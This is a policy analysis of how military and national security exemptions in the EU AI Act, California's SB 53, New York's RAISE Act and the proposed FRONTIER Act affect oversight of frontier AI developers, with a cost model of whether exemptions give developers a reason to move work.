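# Do Security Exemptions in AI Law Move Frontier Development into Less Overseen Settings?

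## What is a security exemption, and what would it mean for AI work to move?

A security exemption, also called a carve-out, frees military, defence or national security work from some or all of the duties in a law. Legislators wrote such exemptions into data protection law and many other laws before they wrote any for artificial intelligence, and their reasons have changed little. Recital 24 of the EU's AI Act cites the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and public international law, which already applies to armed forces. Governments also want exemptions because a published safety report on a military system can help an enemy defeat it.

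AI makes these provisions more consequential because one model can serve a bank, a school and an air force. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Only a few developers (the companies or bodies that train such models) can build one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers also sell to defence ministries. This raises the worry that if the law requires close oversight of civilian work but only loose oversight of military work, a developer might do its most advanced work through government partnerships, in a less overseen setting, meaning one where fewer independent people can see, test or stop the work.

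### Four forms of exemption

Some exemptions depend on the system's purpose. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Verfassungsblog, 2024). The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work.

Other exemptions depend on who is acting. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the White House budget office's rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Some of those rules do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum's definition of an agency excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors run for national defence research. It also excludes AI inside a National Security System, a legal category that includes computer systems for intelligence, military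 command and weapons. That exclusion works more like an exemption by purpose, and real texts often mix the forms. The memorandum binds agencies, not developers, so it affects developers only through what their agency customers must do.

A law can also exempt security work through its definition of risk. California's law on frontier models, SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over a billion dollars of damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The law still applies to the developer and the model, but the developer does not have to include risk from that activity in the assessment.

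Finally, a law can keep the duty but let the developer withhold the result. SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published safety documents to protect national security. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as the security concern permits, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. Another clause in SB 53 does not fit neatly into any of the four forms. Under that clause, the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. How much of the law this sets aside depends on what federal contracts require.

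The form of an exemption determines what has to change for a developer to benefit. Under the EU's wording, the developer has to give up every civilian customer for that system. Under an exemption by actor, somebody else has to run the work. A narrower definition of risk lets the developer assess less, and a right to redact lets it publish less, without moving the work in either case.

Exempt work is still governed by other rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders a separate governance policy for AI in national security systems, along with standard testing methods and a classified annex. The policy is supposed to match the civilian rules as far as is appropriate. The relevant comparison is therefore between the civilian rules and the national security rules, which are partly classified.

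### The stages of a model's life

"AI work" covers several activities, and a developer can move one without moving the others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages that overlap in practice. After collecting and cleaning data, a developer begins pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few sites can host it, so it is the hardest stage to relocate and probably the hardest to hide.

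After pretraining, developers make the base model useful by training it further on examples from a particular field, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This further training needs much less computing power than pretraining but far more human labour. Developers can also adapt a trained model for a customer through more training, different safeguards or new tools. An intelligence agency, for example, might want a model trained on its own files, or one that refuses fewer requests. Pretraining, further training and adaptation together make up frontier capability work, which creates or extends what a frontier model can do.

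Developers typically alternate between rounds of further training and safety testing until the model meets their specifications, and outside testers may get access before release. Testing can move into a classified setting (a network, facility or programme open only to people with a security clearance and a need to know) while training stays in a commercial data centre.

Another setting is internal use, which outsiders tend to overlook. Stix and colleagues' *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that build them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to change code or launch training runs.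 The users, researchers, journalists and competitors who would notice trouble in a public product do not see internal use. Internal use is therefore less overseen without any security exemption, and any account of what developers would gain by going to the Pentagon has to consider that.

Deployment gives users outside the company access to the finished system. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under this definition, an army counts as a third party. Developers keep monitoring and updating the system after deployment, so adaptation can continue for years on a network that the developer's own staff need clearance to enter.

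### Who can look at the work

Legal duties give outsiders their strongest means of overseeing a developer. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law protects staff responsible for safety who report dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Kwon and Casper see a weakness in this scheme because the emergency office gets summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them.

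Independent testers can find problems that a developer missed or chose not to disclose. Published safety reports let researchers without privileged access compare a company's claims with what the model does. Courts can order a company to produce documents or stop an activity. Journalists use leaks, interviews and records requests, though the US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, not private companies.

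When a developer signs a government contract, it creates government records and puts part of its work within reach of new overseers. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar of national security, lists the people who check classified activity: congressional committees, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general (watchdogs inside agencies) and whistleblowers. Testers with security clearances also belong on the list. Deeks is not reassured by the checks she lists, because Congress has few staff and limited expertise, the courts mostly defer to the executive, and AI adds a system that even its users cannot fully explain. Still, moving into government work replaces one set of overseers with another, and which set sees more is an empirical question.

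### Secrecy and exemption

A security exemption changes which duties apply to AI work. It is easily confused with classification, which restricts who may know about the work. An army that buys an ordinary scheduling assistant and announces the purchase may be using an exempt system that is not secret. A developer can also test a model in secret and still be bound by every safety law.

Secret testing can even add oversight, because someone outside the company examines the model, though the public learns little from it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do, and its agreements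 with developers provide for work in classified environments.

Classified oversight still leaves everyone else with less information. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a voluntary federal scheme that measures models' hacking ability against a classified benchmark. The scheme creates no exemptions, but customers will not know which tests a model took or what counted as a pass. Five senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary, an approach that would keep only some of the information secret.

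Secrecy can also have the same effect as an exemption, even when no legislature has passed one. The National Environmental Policy Act requires all US federal agencies, including the Navy, to study the environmental effects of major projects. When the Navy built weapons storage in Hawaii that could hold nuclear warheads, a federal appeals court ruled in *Catholic Action of Hawaii v. Brown* (1980) that secrecy did not cancel this duty, because the Navy could write a statement that disclosed the environmental consequences and left out the classified facts. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). A lower court explained the consequence in *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982), a case about another naval weapons site. Because the Navy may neither admit nor deny that it stores nuclear weapons, no judge can examine whether the project triggered the duty,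 so the statute still bound the Navy but no outsider could enforce it.

Exemption and secrecy often coincide because the same facts lead to both. A model that helps analysts pick targets is exempt from the EU's AI law because its purpose is military, and it is closed to outsiders because it handles classified data. But exemption and secrecy need different remedies, since journalists would still lack clearance if an exemption were repealed, and declassifying a programme would not require anyone to test it.

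### The claim as a chain

The claim that security exemptions push frontier work out of sight has four links:

1. The exemption removes real duties from the developer.
2. That relief gives the developer a reason to move work.
3. Work moves because of it.
4. The new setting is less well overseen, and safety suffers.

The claim is true only if all four links hold. If each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding, assuming the ones before it do, the whole claim has about a 24 per cent chance of being true. Even if one link fails, the others can still be harmful. For example, classified AI could be badly overseen even if exemptions moved no engineers.

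Reading the law is mostly enough to tell whether an exemption removes real duties. The evidence is a duty, backed by a penalty, that lapses once the work counts as defence work. If the developer must carry out the same assessment anyway for the civilian version of the model, or if military rules require an equivalent one, the exemption removes little. But readers can check only published rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) draws on primary legal texts and records the confirmed absence of a rule as a finding. If a government doesn't publish its defence rules, a researcher using this method cannot tell a missing rule from an unpublished one.

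A developer has a financial reason to move only if it would save more on compliance than it would lose in civilian sales and spend on secure facilities and cleared staff. Vogiatzoglou argues that in Europe, building systems solely for national security to avoid the AI Act might not be profitable. A company memo recommending a defence-only version for legal reasons would be strong evidence that the company had a reason to move.

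The claim that safety suffers has to be tested against a fair baseline. Bengio and colleagues note that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, especially those in internal use. A classified programme may look opaque compared with a published product that has outside testers, but no more opaque than a company's own unreleased model. Evidence that safeguards were dropped without independent review, or that accidents went unreported, would support the claim. Evidence that testers with security clearance found faults and got them fixed would count against it.

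The causal link, that work moves because of the exemption, is the hardest to establish, since it depends on what the developer would have done if the law had contained no exemption. In a hypothetical case, an army wants a model that can read its maintenance records and draft repair orders. A developer takes its commercial model, trains it further on army data and installs it on a classified network, where the civilian safety law does not apply. Work has moved, but the exemption did not cause the move, because the army needed the model for its own reasons and would have signed the same contract without the exemption. Still, without the exemption, the army's version might have come with a safety assessment.

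The exemption would have moved the work if the developer had originally planned to sell the repair model to airlines too, but dropped that plan because its lawyers advised that a defence-only version would be exempt from the law.

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the exemption, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether contract talks began before the law existed, compare countries with and without an exemption, or compare developers above and below a law's size threshold. Timing alone is weak evidence, since a rise in military demand for AI could coincide with a new law and produce the same pattern. For example, the Pentagon's signed agreements with AI companies show that the military wanted the work, but give outsiders very little evidence about whether the developers were also trying to avoid a regulator.

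## What do AI laws exempt for defence and national security?

The EU's AI Act excludes military and national security systems from its scope in a single sentence. California's law has no such exclusion, but a definition, a right to redact and a clause near the end have some of the same effect. How far a developer is exempt depends on details of wording that summaries of these laws tend to omit.

### How the EU exclusion works

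The Act excludes systems that serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, but only "where and in so far" as they do so, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's online copy of the provision. The "in so far" wording means the Act can cover one use of a system but not another. A supplier that offers the same system for any other purpose loses the exclusion, because the system no longer serves "exclusively" those purposes.

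Recital 24 explains how these words should apply. (Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.) Suppose a company sells one image-recognition system to an air force and a port operator. The company must make the system comply because it put the system on the market for mixed purposes, but the air force's use is outside the Act. Now suppose the company sold only to the port, and the air force later bought a copy and modified it. The air force's use is again outside the Act, and the company must still meet its obligations for the product it sold to the port. In both cases, the company does the same compliance work as it would without a military customer.

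Moving a system from military to civilian use is more awkward. If an army lends a purely military system to a flood rescue service for two weeks, the AI Act applies to the rescue work, because the recital covers temporary as well as permanent civilian use. Unless the system already complies, the duty to make it comply falls on "the entity using the AI system". The rescue service would then be responsible for a system it did not build and whose training data it has probably never seen. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect a repurposed military system to count as high-risk in most cases, which would bring in the Act's heaviest duties. They ask what would guarantee compliance if a prison or a military police force borrowed such a system, but do not find an answer.

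The national security exclusion does not cover police work, which makes its boundary hard to draw. The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security as the protection of a state's essential functions against activities that could seriously destabilise it, such as terrorism. Public security covers more general and permanent threats. Vogiatzoglou, on Verfassungsblog, points out that a developer cannot apply this distinction when it puts a product on the market, because it depends on how grave and immediate a later threat turns out to be. A company that relied on the exclusion when selling a counter-terrorism tool to an interior ministry would be taking a risk. She also expects some governments to stretch "national security" to cover areas such as border management, and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent.

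The Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" that does the work, so it covers a private contractor that builds a system only for defence. Without that phrase, the exclusion might have covered an army's own engineers but not a contractor building the same system.

Other rules still apply to excluded systems. For military AI, the recital cites public international law, which Constantino and van der Linden trace from the Hague Regulations of 1907 through the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. One of those protocols requires states, but not developers, to review the legality of new weapons. Constantino and van der Linden add that enforcement of this body of law comes years after the event, if at all. National law governs intelligence agencies. The Dutch intelligence services act of 2017, for example, requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms, and Constantino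 and van der Linden think these requirements may match what the AI Act would have required. They are less confident about member states whose agencies have a record of questionable practices.

EU data protection law also still applies when a private company handles the personal data. According to Vogiatzoglou, the only AI systems it doesn't cover at all are those that process no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU.

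### Does the exclusion reach the model?

The Act regulates a frontier developer separately as the provider of a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, and as the provider of the general-purpose AI model underneath. The Act's scope provision, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 2*, lists "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" as an activity of its own. The model's developer must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

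Article 2(3) excludes AI systems but does not mention models. Read literally, it leaves the model duties in place for a developer that sells to an army. The Act's research exemption names both systems and models, which suggests that the omission was deliberate. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* makes the same distinction in its plain-language summary, which describes an exemption for research before the release of "an AI system or model" but mentions only systems in the military exemption.

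A developer's lawyers would have two arguments that the Act's duties for models don't apply to national security work. First, the opening sentence of Article 2(3) says the Act "shall not, in any event" affect member states' competence over national security, and that sentence is not limited to systems. If the Commission's AI Office demanded the technical file of a model that a contractor had trained for a spy agency, the member state could object that the demand interfered with its competence. Second, model duties begin only when a developer places the model on the EU market, which an agency does not do when it trains a model for its own use. A contractor that trains a model for a single agency might argue the same, but its case is weaker because the Act counts any supply for use in the course of a commercial activity.

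The dispute matters a good deal for a model with one secret customer, and the text alone does not settle it. It hardly matters for a model that also has civilian customers, because the developer already has to meet the duties that apply to models on their account.

The Act's timetable makes the model duties more important because they can be enforced before the duties on high-risk systems apply. In June 2026, Parliament approved a package of amendments that keeps the law's main provisions while easing compliance, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The package delays the high-risk duties to December 2027 for standalone systems in listed areas such as recruitment and policing, and to August 2028 for the remainder (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026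 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*), as did the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks that Brussels mainly gave itself more time.

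Until December 2027, the exclusion mostly exempts developers from system duties that do not yet apply. Frontier developers' current duties are largely the model duties, which the exclusion may not affect. A company that moved work into a defence-only product today to escape the Act would therefore gain rather little.

### The argument from *La Quadrature du Net*

The phrase that exempts private contractors may also be open to challenge in court. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice considered national rules that made telecoms companies keep their customers' data for the security services. The court rejected governments' argument that these rules fell outside EU law because the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, it held that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself, and that EU law applies once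 a government enlists private companies in a field that EU law regulates.

Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, and Vogiatzoglou argues that it therefore contradicts the ruling. She treats the court's case law as part of EU primary law, which includes the treaties and overrides ordinary legislation such as the AI Act. She also sees the clause as a response to the court. In 2021, member states had tried to put almost the same wording into a draft regulation on the privacy of electronic communications, and they later succeeded with the AI Act.

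Constantino and van der Linden conclude more narrowly from the same judgment that the treaty did not force legislators to exempt security AI, and that the exemption was a political choice. The court said that the treaty does not exclude a matter from EU law merely because it concerns national security.

It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that the court stopped governments from using national security to escape duties an EU law had already imposed. Requiring EU legislators to impose duties on defence contractors would go further, since a legislature can ordinarily decide what its own laws cover. The telecoms companies were also acting under compulsion, while a developer chooses to sell a model to an army. But the doubt matters in practice even if the challenge would fail, because a company that designs a product around the exclusion risks a court later narrowing it.

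The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 with a similar clause. States that join do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. Constantino and van der Linden note that a December 2023 draft would have exempted only "essential" security interests, but the final text dropped that word. The exempted activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. Vogiatzoglou finds the clause hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, from the same organisation, contains no general exclusion for national security. The AI convention binds states, not companies, so the clause would affect a developer only if a government copied it into national law.

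### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds for companies. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must produce a safety framework (the published plan for managing catastrophic risk) and risk summaries. All frontier developers must provide a short report with each new model and report serious incidents. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, so it includes the computing power a company uses to adapt a model for an army. The law does not cover models below the compute threshold, regardless of who buys them, so no security exemption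 is needed for them.

A developer must publish a report by the date it deploys a model, and supplying a federal customer counts as deployment. A company that supplies a new frontier model to the Pentagon must therefore publish a report even if no civilian will ever use the model.

Two qualifications weaken this. First, the exception for supplying a model mainly for development or evaluation plainly suits government safety testing, but it might also cover work under a prototype agreement, a flexible kind of US defence contract for building and testing a prototype, while that work remained at the prototype stage. Second, a developer must produce a new report for a changed model only if it has "substantially modified" the original, and the developer's own framework describes how the company decides when a change is large enough. A company could decide that a version made for soldiers, with fewer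 refusals, was not substantially modified.

The law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, so a developer need not assess the risk from what the government lawfully does with a model. The developer must still assess the risk that the government will use the model unlawfully, or that thieves will copy it from a contractor's servers and use it to build a weapon. The exclusion covers only the US federal government, so it does not apply to a sale to the French defence ministry. It also leaves in place a separate duty to report any loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone, although the developer may never learn of such an event on a classified network.

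The law's whistleblower provisions contain the same exclusion. Their protection for warnings about catastrophic risk does not cover a safety employee who fears what the government might lawfully do with a model, though she is still protected if she reports that her employer broke the law.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the exclusion among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. The list also includes dropping the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The analysis does not attribute any change to a particular opponent, so it shows that the exclusion was part of a bargain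 with the bill's critics but not that a developer asked for it.

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm, build in a way to shut down their models and undergo yearly outside audits. SB 53 mostly requires them to write down what they do and publish it. An exemption from SB 53 therefore excuses developers from less than one from SB 1047 would have, usually letting them leave out part of a document rather than skip an audit.

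The clause with the widest potential effect is SB 53's exemption for federal contracts, which sets the law aside only "to the extent" that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract's terms. "To the extent" limits the exemption to the conflicting duty, and "strictly" suggests that the exemption applies only when the developer cannot obey both the law and the contract. A contract that forbade a company to reveal that a model exists would override the duty to publish a report on it, because the report must give the model's release date and intended uses. The company would still have to report incidents confidentially to the state's emergency office, unless another term forbade that as well.

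Legislators fixed the wording of the other exemptions, but the scope of this one depends on contract terms negotiated between the developer and the agency that benefit from it. Some of these contracts are secret, and SB 53 does not require the developer to tell California that it is relying on the clause. To test a claimed conflict, the state attorney general would have to know that the contract existed and then sue, for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

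The right to redact for national security is modest by comparison, because a developer can hide part of a document but must still write it. But the developer keeps the unredacted original, which the law does not require it to send to any official.

### New York and Congress

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, lists the same computing-power and revenue thresholds as California's law, the same exclusion of lawful federal activity and the same rule on redactions. New York is stricter in other respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, against 15 days in California, and penalties reach $3 million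 for repeat violations. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write detailed rules, so it could in principle set how much a defence contractor may redact. The act covers developers that make their models available in New York, which includes every large commercial developer but might not include a specialist contractor serving one agency in Virginia.

A federal law could override both state laws. The proposal with the most detail on frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Its sponsors took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In late August, Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam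 was pressing for a committee session in September to amend it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees had by then approved several other AI measures, but none of the eleven approved bills had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by that date either.

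The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's exclusion of lawful federal activity but treats secret work differently. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for national security reasons may delay publishing its report until it first deploys the model without those obligations, but it must send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the day of the secret deployment. A developer that redacts a published document must also send the Under Secretary the full version. The operative sections have no equivalent of California's clause on federal contracts, so a secrecy term in a contract would delay publication but not cancel the assessment.

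The bill would also add outside checks that neither state has. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also need a licensed verification body to assess them at least every six months. Neither requirement has a defence exception. The bill is less clear about how the checks would work in a classified facility. Developers may impose security measures on the yearly auditors to protect national security, including review on the premises, but the matching provision for verification bodies mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information. A verifier without a clearance could not lawfully read classified files, whatever access the bill grants. It would presumably have to record the gap in its report, since the bill requires verifiers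 to describe any material limit on what they could see.

Adapted models would get closer attention than in California. The Under Secretary, rather than the developer, would set the criteria for a substantial modification. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency order could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions, whoever made them, unless it excluded them, so an order against a commercial model could reach a copy that a developer had adapted for the Pentagon. However, the order could not be based on risk from the Pentagon's own lawful activity, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes such risk.

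The drawback is that the federal government would be both customer and overseer. The bill would bar states from enforcing their own rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, which would displace most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and could sue over violations, but they would not automatically get the report on a secret deployment. The developer would send that report to one official in the same executive branch that had ordered the model. This would still be more oversight than California's contract clause provides, because somebody outside the contract would have to receive the assessment.

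### Other countries

Exclusions for defence are common in general AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI that serves solely national defence or national security purposes, as a presidential decree specifies. Its wording is close to the EU's. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, would instead have exempted products and activities under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. Contractors would have been exempt only for work that one of those officials directed or controlled.

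In most countries, though, developers have few binding rules to be exempt from. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Bans on particular uses of a system were nearly four times as common as bans on particular capabilities. A ban on a use, such as scanning faces in public, does not apply when the user is an exempt army, but the developer may never have had any duty under it. Rules about a model's capabilities bind the developer whoever the customer is, so exemptions from those rules are the ones that could change where frontier work happens.

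### Three models compared

The table applies these texts to an imaginary American company that exceeds every threshold and sells in California, New York and the EU. The company has a commercial model, a version of that model adapted for a defence ministry, and a separate model trained under contract only for an intelligence agency. The ministry and the agency belong to a member state in the EU rows and to the US federal government in the American rows.

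Who trains the model matters most in the last column. If the agency trained the model with its own staff, it would place nothing on the EU market, and a US state could not regulate a federal agency's own work unless Congress clearly allowed it. A contractor becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts the training run, before it supplies the model to anyone, and its published framework must apply to all its frontier models. The contract clause could then remove only the individual duties that the contract's terms make impossible to perform.

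| Law | Commercial model | Same model, adapted for a defence ministry | Model trained only for an intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties on systems | Apply. Transparency since August 2026; most high-risk duties from December 2027 | Do not apply if the company supplies this version only for defence | Do not apply |
| EU AI Act: duties on models | Apply, and the AI Office can enforce them | Apply to the commercial base model; unclear for the adapted version | Unclear, because the exclusion mentions only systems |
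| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, public report, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | The framework applies; a new public report is due if the changes are substantial. The company may leave out risk from lawful federal activity and redact for national security. Conflicting contract terms prevail | As for the adapted version, but a new report is due in any case unless the contract's secrecy terms rule it out |
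| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | Same exclusion of federal activity and same right to redact | Same, because the company also makes models available in New York |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Public report, yearly audit and, for the largest developers, outside assessment at least every six months | Audits continue. If the deployment is secret, any report due goes to the Commerce Department and publication can wait | Same, and publication may never fall due if the model has no other customer |

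## How much would a developer gain by moving work under an exemption?

Whether a developer gains by moving work under a security exemption depends on four yearly amounts. Moving pays when

C + G > R + S

where C is the compliance cost the developer avoids, G is the government revenue it gains by moving, R is the commercial revenue it loses, and S is the cost of secure facilities and cleared staff. Profit would be a better measure than revenue for G and R, but developers rarely publish profits by product.

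A move can pay even without the exemption. If the law had no exemption, the developer would bear the compliance cost wherever it worked, so C would drop out and the move would pay only when G > R + S. The exemption changes the decision only when R + S falls between G and G + C. That range is C wide, so an exemption from a law that costs little to comply with will rarely change a decision, however large the defence contract.

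### A worked example

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 above $20 billion. By July 2025 the Pentagon had announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though a developer may receive much less. A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue and $200 million a year from defence therefore gives a generous estimate of the incentive.

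Compliance costs are harder to estimate. The best-known European estimates come from Renda and colleagues' 2021 study for the European Commission. In that study, a quality management system for high-risk AI costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Frontier developers have costlier duties, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Suppose the law makes the developer employ 100 extra people at $500,000 each, so that C is $50 million. That figure is probably too high, because developers would do much of the testing anyway. Suppose also, as a guess, that secure rooms and staff with security clearances for adapting and running a model cost $100 million a year.

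If the whole company moved, it would gain $250 million and lose $20.1 billion. A developer would more plausibly move a single model. With the exemption, it would gain from doing so if the model would otherwise have earned less than $150 million a year from civilians, compared with $100 million without the exemption. The exemption therefore changes the decision only for a model with civilian revenue between those two figures, or 0.5 to 0.75 per cent of the company's total. That range would not include a developer's main model, though it might include a niche product.

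A contract ten times larger would raise both limits, to $1.95 billion and $1.9 billion, but they would still be $50 million apart. Larger contracts make defence work more attractive without making the exemption more important. If instead compliance cost $500 million a year, the exemption would determine the developer's choice for any model earning between $100 million and $600 million.

Fines do not add to C, because a developer either complies or risks the fine. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3 per cent is $600 million. Even a one-in-ten chance of that fine would cost $60 million on average, more than the assumed $50 million cost of complying. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find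 50 violations and impose the full penalty for each to match that cost. A developer that cared only about money, not its reputation, might therefore value an exemption from California's law at well below $50 million.

Whether a move is worthwhile also depends on the stage of work, because pretraining needs so many chips. If 50,000 chips cost $40,000 each and last four years, they cost $500 million a year, excluding buildings and power. A $200 million contract would not cover a separate secure site on that scale. At these prices, a developer might move adaptation or deployment under an exemption, but it would leave pretraining where it was unless the government supplied the computers.

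### Why a defence-only product may not pay

Vogiatzoglou reaches a similar conclusion about Europe, though she gives no figures. She writes on Verfassungsblog that security agencies may lack the money and skill to build AI systems themselves, and that useful AI typically begins with commercial suppliers before the military adopts it. She says a company that supplies both markets will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the AI Act and one that does not. That seems too strong, since the company could sell the compliant system to both. It would build a second system only if non-compliance brought some benefit, and she doubts the benefit is large, describing the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, transparency and security as very basic.

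Her argument does not cover a product with no civilian market, such as software for guiding missiles. R is then zero, and a defence-only version may well be profitable. But no work moves, because the developer would never have sold the product to civilians.

Civilian law can also shape a military product that is formally exempt from it. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, an Atlantic Council paper sponsored by the company PrimerAI, Cheverton (2025) warns defence officials not to rely on exemptions. Rules for general-purpose models could change which capabilities defence buyers can get, because defence tools are built on the same models. Limits on police use of AI could raise the price of surveillance and counter-terrorism tools for intelligence agencies, since fewer customers would share the development cost. Court rulings on civilian law could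 affect liability outside military operations.

If Cheverton is right, the saving C is smaller than it looks, because a developer has already tested the commercial model it adapts for an army. Cheverton also recommends that defence standards follow civilian ones as far as possible, partly to keep compliance costs low. If a defence ministry took this advice, the saving would be smaller still.

### How firms responded to stricter rules elsewhere

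Economists have studied for decades whether firms move to escape regulation, mostly with data on pollution. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that regulation slows companies less than they claim. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. Some firms can still move even when the average effect is small.

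*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Rema Hanna, 2010) tracks American multinationals from 1966 to 1999, when amendments to the Clean Air Act tightened the rules for some firms more than others. The amendments led regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Michael Greenstone, 2002) compares American counties that met federal air standards with counties that did not, where polluters faced stricter rules. Over 15 years, the counties with stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. The national loss was smaller because some of those jobs moved to the laxer counties.

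Research on finance has found a larger effect. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied American mortgage lenders that take no deposits and so escape much of banking law. These lenders' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. The economists used a model to estimate that heavier regulation of ordinary banks caused about 60 per cent of that growth and better technology about 30 per cent.

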